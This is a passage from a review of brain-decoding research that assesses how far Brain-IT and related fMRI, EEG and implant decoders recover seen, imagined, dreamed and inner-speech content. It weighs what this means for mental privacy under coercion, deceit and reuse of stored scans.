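The criticism fits the two older decoders very well, since they lost more than three quarters of their ability to show the right object. Brain-IT kept about 63 percent of that ability and almost all of the layout, with pixel correlation falling only from 0.337 to 0.321. It therefore does more than identify a category and generate a picture of it. But it still lost over a third of its ability to show the right object, while its CLIP score fell by only about three points. As the Kyoto group had warned, the CLIP score alone would not have revealed most of the loss.

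The test was lenient because the other participants' scans still included the missing group, so Brain-IT could learn about that group from their brains. It was also harsh, because the researchers left out the predicted scans that the full system also trains on. When they added predicted scans of the missing group, Brain-IT recovered the right object 38.6 percent of the time, regaining about two fifths of the accuracy it had lost. The published system, with its 120,000 extra photographs of everyday scenes, would probably lose less than the version in the table.

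All of this still uses the Minnesota recordings. Neither *Concept Generalization* nor the Brain-IT paper tests the decoder on another dataset. Deeprecon would be the obvious choice, but Takagi and Nishimoto's system and Brain-Diffuser both did much worse on it, so there is little reason to expect good results. Another option is a set of recordings described in *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), which come from the same eight people and include trials with simple geometric patterns.

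The Seoul group adapted Brain-IT's encoder to three people who had watched film clips in a weaker, 3-tesla scanner, and used its predictions to help train a video decoder. With a tenth of the real data, these predictions raised the decoder's accuracy at choosing among 50 kinds of content from 18.5 to 23.5 percent. So the encoder can be useful outside the dataset it came from, though this doesn't show that the image decoder would be.

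### False readings

These results support a middle position on mental privacy. Brain-IT recovers real information about a viewed scene, including its layout, and that information goes beyond a handful of broad categories. People worried about brain recordings can cite this without relying on how realistic the pictures look. But no one can tell from a finished reconstruction which details came from the scan and which were added by the generator, and the added details are not facts about the person.

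A false detail does no harm in the laboratory, because researchers can check the reconstruction against the original photograph. But if an investigator claimed that a reconstruction showed what a suspect had seen, the suspect might have no photograph to compare it with. The generator's mistakes are also likely to be plausible, since it learned from ordinary pictures what usually appears in a kitchen or a street. That makes them harder to spot than the blurred errors of older decoders.

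*Concept Generalization* gives figures for such errors, although for a version of MindEye2 and not for Brain-IT. Averaged over kinds of object, 46 percent of the objects that appeared in reconstructions had been in the photograph, and the decoder had added the rest. The decoder added any one kind of object to only 2 percent of the pictures that lacked it, but most kinds are rare, so even that low rate can produce more false appearances than true ones.

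Suppose investigators used this decoder on 1,000 people to find out who had looked at a knife, and ten of them had. At the study's average rates, the decoder would show a knife for about four of those ten, since it recovered 41 percent of objects, and for about 20 of the 990 who had not seen one. About 20 of the 24 people whose reconstructions contained a knife would therefore not have seen one, and the decoder would miss about six of the ten who had. Brain-IT would probably do better, but a lower error rate would not remove the problem when investigators are looking for something rare.

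Investigators could reduce the danger by examining what the decoder extracted before the generator turns it into a picture. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026) proposes such tests because a realistic image may hide errors in the information behind it. One test checks whether the decoded information is enough to distinguish a correct description of the scene from a deliberately altered one. A result such as "probably an animal, 60 percent" would be much less impressive than a detailed picture of a goat, but it would also be less likely to mislead a court.

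Shirakawa and colleagues wrote partly out of concern that exaggerated claims about reconstruction will mislead governments and companies, whether these hope to use the technology or fear unauthorised access to people's minds. A person most needs protection when others act on a convincing picture of something that person never saw, but a rule that restricted only accurate decoders would not cover this case.

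## Whether decoders reach imagination, memory, dreams and inner speech

Every score that Beliy and colleagues report for Brain-IT comes from scans of people looking at photographs. Worries about mental privacy mostly concern things nobody else can see, such as a remembered face or a sentence someone rehearses and decides not to say. Researchers have had real success using other decoders on some of this content, but nearly always with people who were deliberately imagining something the researchers had chosen.

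### What seeing and imagining share

A decoder trained on seen pictures has some chance of working on imagined ones because imagining an object reuses part of the visual system. Some of the most direct evidence appeared in April 2026 and is described in Caltech's *Imagine That*. Varun Wadia, Ueli Rutishauser, Doris Tsao and others recorded single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, a region that helps people recognise objects. The participants were patients with epilepsy whose doctors had temporarily implanted electrodes to monitor their seizures.

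The patients looked at hundreds of images, including faces, animals, plants and small objects such as sunglasses, then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects they had seen. About 40 percent of the neurons that had responded to an object became active again, about as strongly, when the patient imagined it, Wadia said in Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026). The team reconstructed the imagined objects from these responses, which Caltech calls a first for studies of this type.

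Earlier fMRI studies had found that seeing and imagining activate many of the same areas. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* points out that this doesn't establish that they activate the same neurons, since imagery could use separate circuits in the same place. Wadia's recordings remove much of the doubt about this for one region. They may also help explain why imagery is hard to read with a scanner. If only four neurons in ten become active again during imagery, a voxel that blends the activity of all ten will respond more weakly, even when those four fire as strongly as they did during seeing.

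### Why a decoder might still fail

Brain activity is weaker during imagery than during seeing and carries less spatial detail. The loss is greatest in the early visual areas and smaller in later areas that respond to kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2010 experiment by Leila Reddy and others, who trained classifiers to tell four kinds of object apart, a task on which guessing would score 25 percent. Classifiers trained and tested on seen objects scored 67 percent, and those trained and tested on imagined objects scored 50 percent. When the researchers trained on one and tested on the other, the scores were 47 and 52 percent, so switching between seeing and imagining barely lowered accuracy beyond the effect of the weaker signal. In the early visual areas, however, only the classifiers trained and tested on seen objects did better than guessing.

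There are two possible explanations for the difference, and they have different consequences for privacy. Suppose the response of a brain area is

*x* = *A* · *f*(*s*) + noise,

where *s* is what the person sees or imagines, *f* is the code that turns it into a pattern of activity, and *A* is the strength of the response. Imagining might only lower *A*. In that case better scanners, or more repetitions, would steadily improve decoders that had trained on photographs. But imagining might also change *f*. A decoder trained on photographs would then have learned the wrong code, and even a noise-free scan wouldn't fully help it.

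Zhang and colleagues think the evidence fits a different code for imagining than for seeing in early visual cortex, while a weaker signal could be enough to explain the results elsewhere. Part of that evidence comes from people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images voluntarily. Researchers could use activity in these people's primary visual cortex to decode what they were trying to imagine. But a decoder trained on either seeing or imagining and tested on the other was 26.2 percent accurate for them, no better than chance, and 43.9 percent accurate for a comparison group. The brains of people with aphantasia apparently held information about the object in a different form than when seeing it, and they experienced no picture. A decoder could therefore identify content that a person would sincerely deny having imagined.

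Scoring is also harder. Nobody has a copy of a mental image, so researchers compare a reconstruction with a stand-in, usually the picture they asked the person to imagine. If *R* is the reconstruction, *C* the requested picture, *M* the mental image and *d* a measure of distance between pictures, then

|*d*(*R*, *C*) − *d*(*R*, *M*)| ≤ *d*(*C*, *M*).

A decoder's measured error can differ from its true error by as much as the requested picture differs from the one the person imagines, and nobody can measure how much those pictures differ. The difference is probably small for a picture the person has just memorised and large if the request was simply for "a mammal". More trials don't remove it, because someone who pictures a different giraffe from the one requested may do so every time.

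### Photograph decoders on imagined pictures

*NSD-Imagery* (Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues, 2025) reports the test most relevant to Brain-IT, because it used the same eight people in Minnesota whose scans Brain-IT trained on. Before returning for another session in the 7-tesla scanner, all eight memorised 18 items and a letter that stood for each. Six items were bars and crosses, six were complex pictures (five photographs from the original experiment and a painting), and six were single words such as "stripes" or "banana".

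During the imagery trials, only the letter appeared. The participant had three seconds to imagine the item as vividly as possible inside a frame on the screen, then pressed a button to say whether the image had been vivid. Each person imagined each item 16 times. According to Zhang and colleagues, all the published scores use averages over repeated trials, so none measures how well a decoder does with a single passing thought.

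Kneeland and colleagues gave the recordings to five decoders that had trained only on seen pictures. Online raters saw the correct picture and two reconstructions by the same decoder, one of the correct item and one of another item from the same set of six. They chose the reconstruction that looked more like the picture, and guessing would be right half the time. A year later, *MIRAGE* (Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) added a decoder designed for imagery, though it too trained only on seen pictures. The table shows how often raters chose correctly. It leaves out Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder, which did no better than chance overall, even with seen pictures.

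| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Complex pictures, seen | Complex pictures, imagined | Words, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% |
| iCNN | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% | 55.7% |

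These results suggest that decoders of seen pictures can also work on imagined ones. With complex pictures, four of the five decoders lost only three to seven percentage points when the pictures were imagined rather than seen. The image generator can't account for this, since it had shaped both of the reconstructions that raters compared. But MindEye2, the best of the five on seen complex pictures, lost 26 points on imagined ones and did no better than guessing on imagined shapes. A decoder's performance on photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on imagined pictures.

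The raters' task was also easy. The complex pictures included doughnuts, a surfer and an animal with a beak, so a decoder that recovered nothing more than "food" would usually pass. Stricter measures fell much further. One way to compare them is to ask how much of a decoder's advantage over guessing survives the move from seeing to imagining:

(imagined score − chance) / (seen score − chance).

For MIRAGE, this ratio is 0.83 for the raters' choices and 0.47 for pixel correlation, which fell from 0.221 to 0.104. So the general idea of a picture seems to survive better than its layout, though raters don't judge by meaning alone.

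In a 2024 study of three people, Naoko Koide-Majima, Shinji Nishimoto and Kei Majima reported that their decoder identified which memorised natural image a person was imagining in 75.6 percent of two-way comparisons, compared with 50.4 percent for the iCNN method. Zhang and colleagues note that each method was judged by its own measure of similarity, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of measure.

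In MIRAGE, Kneeland and colleagues say they want to go beyond decoding what people are looking at. They see the technology's real potential in showing mental images, which they call "the private, internal world of our thoughts", and hope it will help patients who can't communicate. Their most successful method combined a simple linear decoder, compact image features and guidance from text. More elaborate networks seem to learn quirks of the photograph data that don't help when the signal is faint.

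### What this suggests about Brain-IT

Neither set of tests included Brain-IT, whose designers mention imagery only as a possible use. Anyone with the published code could test it on imagery without new scans, because the existing imagery recordings come from people whose brain data the system was trained on.

It is hard to predict how well Brain-IT would decode imagined scenes. Kneeland and colleagues suspect that MindEye2 failed because the very detailed CLIP features behind its generator break down when the signal is weak. Brain-IT uses the same generator for its semantic branch, and it is also an elaborate network, a type that did badly in the MIRAGE comparisons. But its low-level branch resembles iCNN, which lost only three points on complex pictures and nine on shapes. Brain-IT might therefore recover the rough layout of an imagined scene but get the objects wrong.

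Consumer headsets, which record electrical activity at the scalp, are further behind. These recordings carry some information about what people imagine, but Zhang and colleagues found no study that had used them to reconstruct an imagined picture and scored the result against a target picture. In the largest public dataset of this kind, participants see the target for four seconds in every trial, shortly before they imagine it, so a decoder that succeeded on this dataset might be picking up their memory of the picture they had just seen.

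### Scenes that nobody has shown

Imagining includes recalling a memorised photograph, but people also compose scenes they have never seen, and these scenes make up much of what they would want to keep private. In a search that ended in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that every reconstruction of imagery that had been scored against a picture involved recall.

In November, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) published a test in *AVID* that comes closer to composing. Nine Mandarin speakers aged 18 to 25 lay in a 5-tesla scanner with their eyes closed, listened to short spoken descriptions and imagined what they heard. The descriptions came from pictures, but the participants heard only the words. All nine imagined 800 everyday scenes, and seven also imagined 400 sparse arrangements whose descriptions specified details such as an object's colour and position. Each person imagined every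 item twice. All nine had reported fairly vivid imagery on a questionnaire.

The researchers trained four existing decoders on these recordings of imagery instead of relying on what the decoders had learned from recordings of vision. MindEye did best on the test with everyday scenes. Its reconstructions matched the correct description better than a wrong one 68 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the network used for matching. Guessing would score 50 percent.

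The sparse arrangements are more revealing because the description determines the right answer. The next table gives the highest average score among the four decoders for each detail.

| Detail | Best decoder | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 35.6% | 25.8% |
| Position | 35.3% | 20.0% |
| Identity of the object or character | 3.4% | 1.05% |

These scores are above chance but would be useless to anyone trying to find out what a person had in mind. Even the best decoder got the identity wrong more than 96 times in 100. The Minnesota participants imagined each item 16 times instead of twice, and their raters had only two options to choose from, so the gap between these scores and Minnesota's 83 percent doesn't show that composed scenes are far harder to decode than recalled ones.

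Unlike people recalling memorised pictures, AVID's participants had just heard a sentence, so a decoder might pick up their understanding of the words rather than a mental picture. Shen and colleagues left out the parts of the brain that respond to speech sounds, and in a stricter check they also removed areas specialised for language. Their results suggest that some of the information lies outside both sets of areas. But early visual cortex supplied only about 5 percent of the recording points the decoders used, so the decoders may have relied more on what the scene meant than on how it looked. That distinction may not matter much for privacy, because most people would object as strongly to someone learning what they were thinking about as to someone seeing a picture of it.

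### Recalled videos and dreams

Words may suit this kind of information better than pictures. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched videos and fitted linear decoders to translate their brain activity into the features a language model computes from the videos' captions. To write a description, the method starts with candidate text and changes it word by word to bring its features closer to those decoded from the brain. This produced well-structured sentences about what the person was watching.

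Horikawa then applied the method to scans of the same people recalling videos, and it generated descriptions of the recalled content too. It worked without data from the brain's main language areas, so it doesn't seem to depend on people silently describing the video to themselves. That would be an important advantage for someone who has lost language after a stroke, but it also means that keeping one's inner voice quiet may not be enough to protect privacy.

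Horikawa could check the descriptions because the participants were trying to recall known videos. The method does not choose from a fixed list, so it is more flexible than a classifier, but its output is also easier to misread. A language model can turn weak evidence into a confident-sounding sentence, much as an image generator can turn it into a sharp picture.

Dreams are different because the dreamer doesn't choose what to imagine. In 2013 Horikawa, Masako Tamaki, Yoichi Miyawaki and Yukiyasu Kamitani published the best-known attempt to decode them. They repeatedly woke three volunteers sleeping in a scanner and asked what they had just been seeing. Decoders trained on pictures seen while awake could predict some of the objects in these reports. *The Autonomous Mind*, a discussion of the right to freedom of thought, counts this among the significant advances in "brain-reading". In 2017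 Horikawa and Kamitani studied dreamed objects again, using features from a deep neural network.

The dream experiments are an exception to the rule that a decoder works only if people try to imagine something. But the volunteers had agreed to sleep in a scanner, and the researchers checked the decoder against the volunteers' own reports. A report made on waking may leave out much of the dream or tidy it up. Zhang and colleagues found no reconstructions scored against an actual image except those of recalled pictures, so producing an accurate picture of a dream remains a goal.

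### Inner speech

The most impressive decoding of unspoken words relies on electrodes inside the brain. The Texas language decoder, which uses fMRI, recovers the gist of an imagined story more than its exact words. Erin Kunz, Benyamin Abramovich Krasa and Francis Willett led the main electrode study at Stanford University, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025). The four participants already had sensors in the motor cortex, which controls movement, including that of speech. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people, and one had had a brain-stem stroke, according to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*.

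The team recorded brain activity while participants tried to say words or only imagined saying them. Imagined words produced patterns much like those of attempted words. The researchers then built a system that displayed imagined sentences on a screen in real time, and tested it with three of the participants. It had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, whereas earlier decoders of inner speech could handle only a few. The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts* reports 74 percent accuracy.

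The participants imagined sentences that the researchers had given them, and they wanted the system to understand. For people with paralysis, this was less tiring than trying to speak. But NINDS, the US government's institute for neurological research, describes a concern that such a device could expose thoughts a person didn't mean to say aloud. The Stanford team tested this with tasks that often prompt inner speech, such as counting and remembering a sequence, and could decode some aspects of that speech even though the participants weren't trying to communicate it.

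This is stronger evidence of a threat to mental privacy than anything in the Brain-IT paper. Still, the implant picked up only a few predictable words in a task the researchers had designed. The signals also came from an area that prepares speech, so they reveal little about thoughts that never take the form of words. People seem to vary in how much they think in words. Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told The New York Times (2025) that "some people really seem to think this way".

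The researchers also tried two safeguards. The first is for people who communicate by attempting to speak. Attempted and imagined speech are similar, but a decoder can learn to distinguish them along what the team calls a "motor-intent" dimension. When participants mixed attempted and imagined sentences, the computer ignored the imagined ones. The second is for people who prefer to use inner speech. The system stays locked until the user thinks of a keyword.

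Both safeguards protect well against accidental disclosure but much less well against whoever controls the software. The recordings still contain the imagined words, and a designer could choose not to use the motor-intent signal to filter out inner speech. A password protects only users whose devices require one.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, presented its own speech system on 24 March 2026. Noqta's *Neuralink's VOICE Trial Restores Speech for ALS Patient Using Brain Implant* (2026) reports that, in a video, the implant turned silent brain signals into audible speech for Kenneth Shock, who has ALS and takes part in the company's VOICE trial. Shock trained the system by first saying phrases aloud, then only moving his lips, and finally making no movement at all.

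The hi-tech.ua headline *Neuralink voiced the thoughts of a person who cannot speak* is misleading in two ways. Shock can still speak, although ALS makes him hard to understand, according to Techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet* (2026). The engineers also say they aim to decode the intention to speak, which is narrower than voicing thoughts, and Shock was deliberately producing sentences for the machine. A company video can't establish how often the system gets sentences wrong, so the Stanford study remains the better evidence.

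Progress with implants says little about what Brain-IT could do, because Brain-IT works from slow fMRI signals, mainly in visual areas.

### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could run two useful tests without new scans. The first is to run Brain-IT on the Minnesota imagery recordings. Zhang and colleagues propose the second, which would help show whether imagining changes the brain's code or only weakens the signal. Researchers would take a model fitted to seen pictures and adjust it to imagery in two ways, first by changing only the strength of the response in each area, then by refitting it completely. If the complete refit predicted new imagery trials clearly better, the code for imagining would probably differ from the code for seeing.

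Neither test would cover content that the researchers hadn't chosen. Testing that would require a volunteer to choose privately what to imagine, imagine it once, and then draw it or describe it in writing. The record would stay sealed until the decoder had produced its output. Zhang and colleagues suggest such records as one way to score imagery that has no original picture. Because the record would be an imperfect copy of the mental image, some volunteers should also imagine the same scene on another day to check whether the decoder's outputs were consistent.

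Independent judges would then match each answer to one of, say, 100 sealed records. Many records should describe similar scenes, so a decoder couldn't succeed by recovering the topic alone. The volunteers should include people with weak or no mental imagery, since both the Minnesota and the Chinese participants were selected in ways that probably made decoding easier.

Success would show that a decoder can recover freely chosen private content from someone who is concentrating on it. Privacy concerns also cover thoughts that people aren't trying to convey, so the experiment needs a second part. In some sessions, volunteers would look at photographs, as the original Minnesota participants did, and afterwards write down anything else that had crossed their minds. If judges could match the decoder's output to those stray thoughts, a scan made for one purpose would be revealing unrelated thoughts.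 Decoding would still depend on a person's effort if judges could match only the scenes that volunteers had deliberately imagined.

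## Whether a brain can be decoded without the person's consent

The participants in these decoding experiments were volunteers who tried to follow the researchers' instructions. People who worry about mental privacy are concerned with other situations. Police might force a suspect into a scanner, or a doctor might scan a patient on a false pretext. A person in the scanner might try to keep a thought hidden. Someone else might decode a volunteer's stored scans years after the experiment, for a purpose the volunteer hadn't agreed to. Someone might buy a headset to improve their concentration without knowing what else its recordings reveal.

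A person can cooperate with brain decoding without consenting to it. A suspect may do so under threat, for example, and a patient may do so because they believe a lie. Experiments can measure how much cooperation a decoder needs, but even one that needs a great deal could be used on someone who has not freely agreed.

### What Brain-IT needs from a new person

Brain-IT can't immediately decode a scan from someone who wasn't in its training data. It uses a separate voxel embedding, a list of 512 numbers, for each voxel of each person's brain, and it has none for a new person. Fitting these embeddings takes calibration data, so the new person first has to look at known pictures in a scanner.

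To adapt the system to a new person, Beliy and colleagues first fit the encoder to that person, then use the result to assign each voxel to one of the 128 clusters and to choose starting values for its decoding embedding. They then repeat the usual training, but freeze the shared network and adjust only the new person's embeddings. The adapted encoder also predicts responses to photographs the person has never seen, which adds synthetic examples to the few real ones.

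For 40,000 voxels, this means fitting about 20 million numbers (40,000 × 512). An hour of scans can be enough because the frozen network has already learned to turn brain activity into image features, and it limits what the new numbers can do. The fitting only has to work out what each voxel responds to.

With one hour of data from each new person, Brain-IT matched the two-way CLIP score of 93.0 percent that MindEye2 needed forty hours to reach. One-hour Brain-IT was also close to forty-hour MindEye2 on two stricter measures, slightly ahead on pixel correlation (0.331 against 0.322) and slightly behind on EfficientNet distance (0.648 against 0.619, where lower is better).

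The team then tried even less data, but only with the first participant.

| Data from the first participant | Pixel correlation | CLIP, two-way | EfficientNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.336 | 91.3% | 0.706 |
| 30 minutes | 0.378 | 93.3% | 0.652 |
| 1 hour | 0.396 | 94.7% | 0.619 |

This participant is easier to decode than the others. The four-person averages imply that the other three had a mean pixel correlation of only about 0.31 after an hour, so their 15-minute results would probably be worse than those in the table. The 15-minute figure may also be too low. The paper equates 15 minutes with 450 scans, but participants saw one picture every four seconds, so 450 pictures would take half an hour.

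The "new" people also came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, so these results show only that Brain-IT needs little data from a practised and attentive volunteer in a familiar scanner. The team did not test unwilling people.

One part of adapting the system to a new person, assigning their voxels to clusters, could probably be done from an anatomical scan alone. When the researchers clustered voxels by anatomical position instead of function, the full system's CLIP score fell only from 96.4 to 95.6 percent. The embeddings would still require recordings of the person's brain activity while they looked at pictures.

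### Resisting a decoder

Much of the evidence on whether people can resist decoding comes from the Texas language decoder. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate decoder for each of three people in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. All belonged to the laboratory, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), and each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories over 15 sessions.

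For each person, the researchers fitted an encoder that predicts the brain's response to a sequence of words. During decoding, the language model GPT-1 generates several likely continuations of the text so far. The encoder predicts the response to each one, and the method keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the scan. It repeats this until it has decoded the whole story. One fMRI image can reflect up to about 20 words, so many possible sentences could fit the scan. The language model rules out the unlikely ones.

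The decoder's output is a paraphrase. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Scientific American reported that the decoder captured the meaning better than chance at 72 to 82 percent of the time points in the stories, but it struggled with pronouns and couldn't recover names. UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* uses a stricter standard and reports that the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify which one from the output.

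When participants silently named animals or told themselves a different story while listening, the decoder "just kind of fell apart entirely", Huth told Scientific American. In another test, participants heard several speakers at once, and the decoder reconstructed the words of the one they were paying attention to. The decoder therefore seems to depend on what a person pays attention to, which they can change at will.

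This offers real protection and requires no equipment. But the three participants were cooperating with the study as a whole, and the researchers had told them what to do. A frightened person might not manage to name animals for an hour, and someone who didn't realise that a scan could reveal language wouldn't know when to start. Resistance also produced gibberish, so an interrogator could probably tell something was wrong and apply more pressure.

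An operator might also train a decoder on recordings of people who were resisting, so that it learned to separate the story from the distraction. The Texas tests don't rule this out. *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (2024) reports an improvement of more than 40 percent over existing language decoders and expects further gains from better language models. It repeats the finding that accurate decoding has required cooperation, but still recommends preparing privacy rules for better decoders. Higher accuracy with willing participants wouldn't necessarily defeat resistance, though people would have to disrupt the decoding more to prevent it.

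Beliy and colleagues did not test resistance to Brain-IT. Counting backwards might protect a viewed picture less well than a story, since parts of the visual system respond to whatever is in front of the eyes even when the mind is elsewhere. But a person can also shut their eyes, look away from the central dot or move their head, and any of these would damage the recording. In any case, someone who puts a photograph on a screen has no need to decode it. Resistance would matter more if Brain-IT worked on imagined scenes, and a person can simply decline to imagine one. (The password on Stanford's inner-speech implant gives its user a similar veto by technical means.)

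### Using other people's brains

The Texas team also tried decoding each person's brain activity with a decoder trained on the other participants, and UT Austin reported that the results were unintelligible. In 2023 this looked like a second safeguard, because a working decoder required many hours of the target's cooperation.

A year later, Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, weakened that safeguard. They published the work in the journal *Current Biology* the following year, as *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Huth and Tang, 2025). Their method treats one person as the target and two others as references. The references each listen to ten hours of stories, which is enough to train good decoders for their own brains. The target and the references also experience some of the same material, and the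 researchers use their responses to it to fit a converter from one brain to another. If **x** is the activity across the target's voxels, the converter estimates the matching activity in a reference brain as

**r** = *W* **x**,

where *W* is a table of weights. The reference person's decoder then works on **r** as if it were that person's own scan.

The shared material could be stories or silent films. Each of the three participants took a turn as the target, and the test used a new story that the target heard once.

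| How the team built the decoder | Score, in standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|
| Ten hours of the target's own story listening | 15.3 |
| Converter fitted on 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 |
| Converter fitted on 70 minutes of silent films | 8.3 |

With silent films, the borrowed decoder scored 54 percent as high as one trained on ten hours of the target's own data (8.3 / 15.3). It recovered the meaning less precisely and less consistently. The 54 percent is a ratio of scores, not the share of words recovered. Borrowed decoders also beat decoders trained only on the same small amount of the target's own data.

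Tang and Huth developed the method partly for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often affects understanding as well as speech. Someone who can't follow ten hours of stories may still be able to watch a film. Using films also makes the method more worrying, because the person has to do less and has fewer clues about the purpose. Someone who agrees to watch silent films has no obvious reason to expect a language decoder. Tang and Huth stress that the converter still needs data collected with the person's cooperation, but they also warn that people can no longer tell from the kind of data they provide what a decoder could recover.

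Experts disagree about whether decoders will come to need less data from each person. Martin Schrimpf, a computational neuroscientist at EPFL in Switzerland, guessed in Scientific American that decoders will need less customisation as researchers find more in common between brains. Huth expected the opposite, because more accurate models would capture more of the differences between brains. There is evidence for both views. Wang (2025) pooled non-invasive recordings from 159 people in four languages and reported strong generalisation across people. But *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that more data from each person helped more than data from additional people, at least with eight participants and 13.5 hours from each.

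The two predictions are compatible because building a rough decoder for a new person takes less and less of that person's time, while building the best decoder still takes many hours. A rough decoder could already be enough to threaten privacy, since someone looking for a secret may only need the gist.

### Force and deceit

Until recently, the rarity of the equipment would have been another obstacle. The Minnesota recordings come from a 7-tesla scanner, which few hospitals have. Tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have 3-tesla scanners, according to *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (Iyer, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that aimed to produce reconstructions within seconds.

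Iyer and colleagues adapted a slimmed-down version of MindEye2, already trained on seven of the Minnesota participants, to one new person using about an hour of that person's 3-tesla scans. In a second session, they displayed reconstructions while the person was still in the scanner. They then simulated faster and slower analyses of recorded data to measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy. One test was to pick the viewed picture out of 50, where guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time. All the scores below come from a single viewing of each picture.

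| Scanner and analysis | Delay | Right picture out of 50 | Reconstruction, two-way CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tesla, full analysis | 1 day | 78% | 78.5% |
| 3 tesla, full analysis | 1 day | 76% | 72.1% |
| 3 tesla, at the end of each run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 65.0% |
| 3 tesla, slow real-time | 36 seconds | 58% | 63.7% |
| 3 tesla, fast real-time | 14.5 seconds | 36% | 62.9% |

The first two rows compare different people, so the gap between them isn't due only to the magnet. But a decoder trained mostly on 7-tesla data can work in an ordinary scanner. The fast reconstructions are poor, with a CLIP score not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. More than half of the delay is the wait of about eight seconds for the blood response, which a faster computer would not shorten.

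The new participant was Rishab Iyer, the paper's first author. He kept his eyes on a dot and answered a memory question about each of 693 picture presentations per session. Because he was very cooperative, the study removes an equipment obstacle but does not address the problem of decoding an unwilling person's brain.

A person physically forced into a scanner could ruin the calibration by moving or closing their eyes. Sedation would stop the movement but would also suppress or change the brain activity that the decoder needs. Threats are more likely to work than physical force, because a frightened person may lie still and look at the pictures. The operator could check the calibration by testing whether the decoder recovered pictures that both the operator and the person knew. Real-time analysis would give the operator the result within minutes.

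To extract a secret, the operator would then have to make the suspect think about it, and the suspect could think about something else. A decoder that works on photographs may also fail on a memory. The successes with imagined pictures all involved cooperative people, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such reconstructions are unsuitable as evidence of memory or intent. None of these experiments supports the idea that a forced scan could extract a secret, though it could still produce a convincing false picture.

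Deceit is a more serious possibility, because a deceived person doesn't try to resist. A hospital could tell a patient that a silent film was there to pass the time, then use the patient's brain responses to fit a converter. Staff would have to run a functional scan, since most hospital MRI scans show anatomy rather than moment-to-moment brain activity. With 70 minutes of film and suitable reference participants, they might obtain a rough language decoder without the patient's knowledge.

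However, the published test of that method used a story playing in the participant's headphones. People running a deceptive scan would want the patient's private thoughts, which might not come to mind at the right time. Building a decoder for a deceived person looks feasible with existing methods, but no one has shown that it could be used to learn something the person wanted to hide.

Some patients can neither consent nor refuse. Doctors hope to use decoders to look for awareness in people who don't respond. Zhang and colleagues warn that doctors might mistake a convincing picture that came mostly from the image generator for a sign of awareness, or take a failed reconstruction to mean that a patient lacks awareness when the patient was only asleep or unable to see the screen.

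### Scans already in storage

The Texas team found that a person has to cooperate both for researchers to train the decoder and for them to use it. Both safeguards operate while the person is in the scanner. A volunteer's stored recordings may already contain everything this cooperation produced, including hours of attentive viewing and a log of which picture appeared when. The volunteer can't go back and disrupt the decoding of those recordings by naming animals.

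The Weizmann team used the Minnesota scans to decode the same kind of content more accurately, which reveals little about the volunteers. It is harder to say whether volunteers agreed to three other kinds of reuse.

Archived scans of a volunteer watching a film could also be used to decode language. Under Tang and Huth's method, they could supply the volunteer's half of the data needed to build a converter between brains. The analyst would not have to contact the volunteer again, because new reference participants could watch the same film and listen to the stories. The resulting language decoder could then process any other scans of that volunteer in the archive, including periods of rest between films. It is unknown whether it would produce anything intelligible from those scans. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* acknowledges that even the Stanford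 implant, with electrodes in the brain, could not decode complete, intelligible sentences during free-form thinking, and a decoder using the slow fMRI signal is unlikely to do better soon.

A volunteer's scans can also be used to decode somebody else. Brain-IT needs only an hour of scanning from a new person because its shared network learned from all its training participants. Zhang and colleagues note that the decoders used to reconstruct imagined pictures were trained on recordings, such as the Minnesota ones, that people had provided for experiments on perception. They suggest that consent forms could state whether researchers may apply the resulting models to content that people generate in their own minds. This would be an easy improvement, although a form can only mention uses that somebody has already thought of. Withdrawing consent later would also have limited effect, because deleting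 a recording doesn't remove what a network has learned from it.

The remaining kind of reuse draws statistical inferences about a person's traits or risks, such as a tendency to depression, without decoding their thoughts. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) separates a narrow sense of mental privacy, which concerns what someone is thinking, feeling or perceiving at a particular time, from a broad sense, which concerns these inferences. A recording of someone looking at photographs of giraffes may reveal nothing about their private thoughts and still contain signs of disease. Ienca argues that this can wrong a person even if nobody learns what they were thinking, because others may use the resulting profile to exclude them or charge them more.

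Reusing stored scans is easier than forcing or deceiving someone into a new one, because it requires no further cooperation from the person. For the Minnesota photographs, decoded thoughts pose little risk at present. Inferences about health are a separate risk, which a volunteer can't judge from how dull the experiment was.

### From the scanner to the headset

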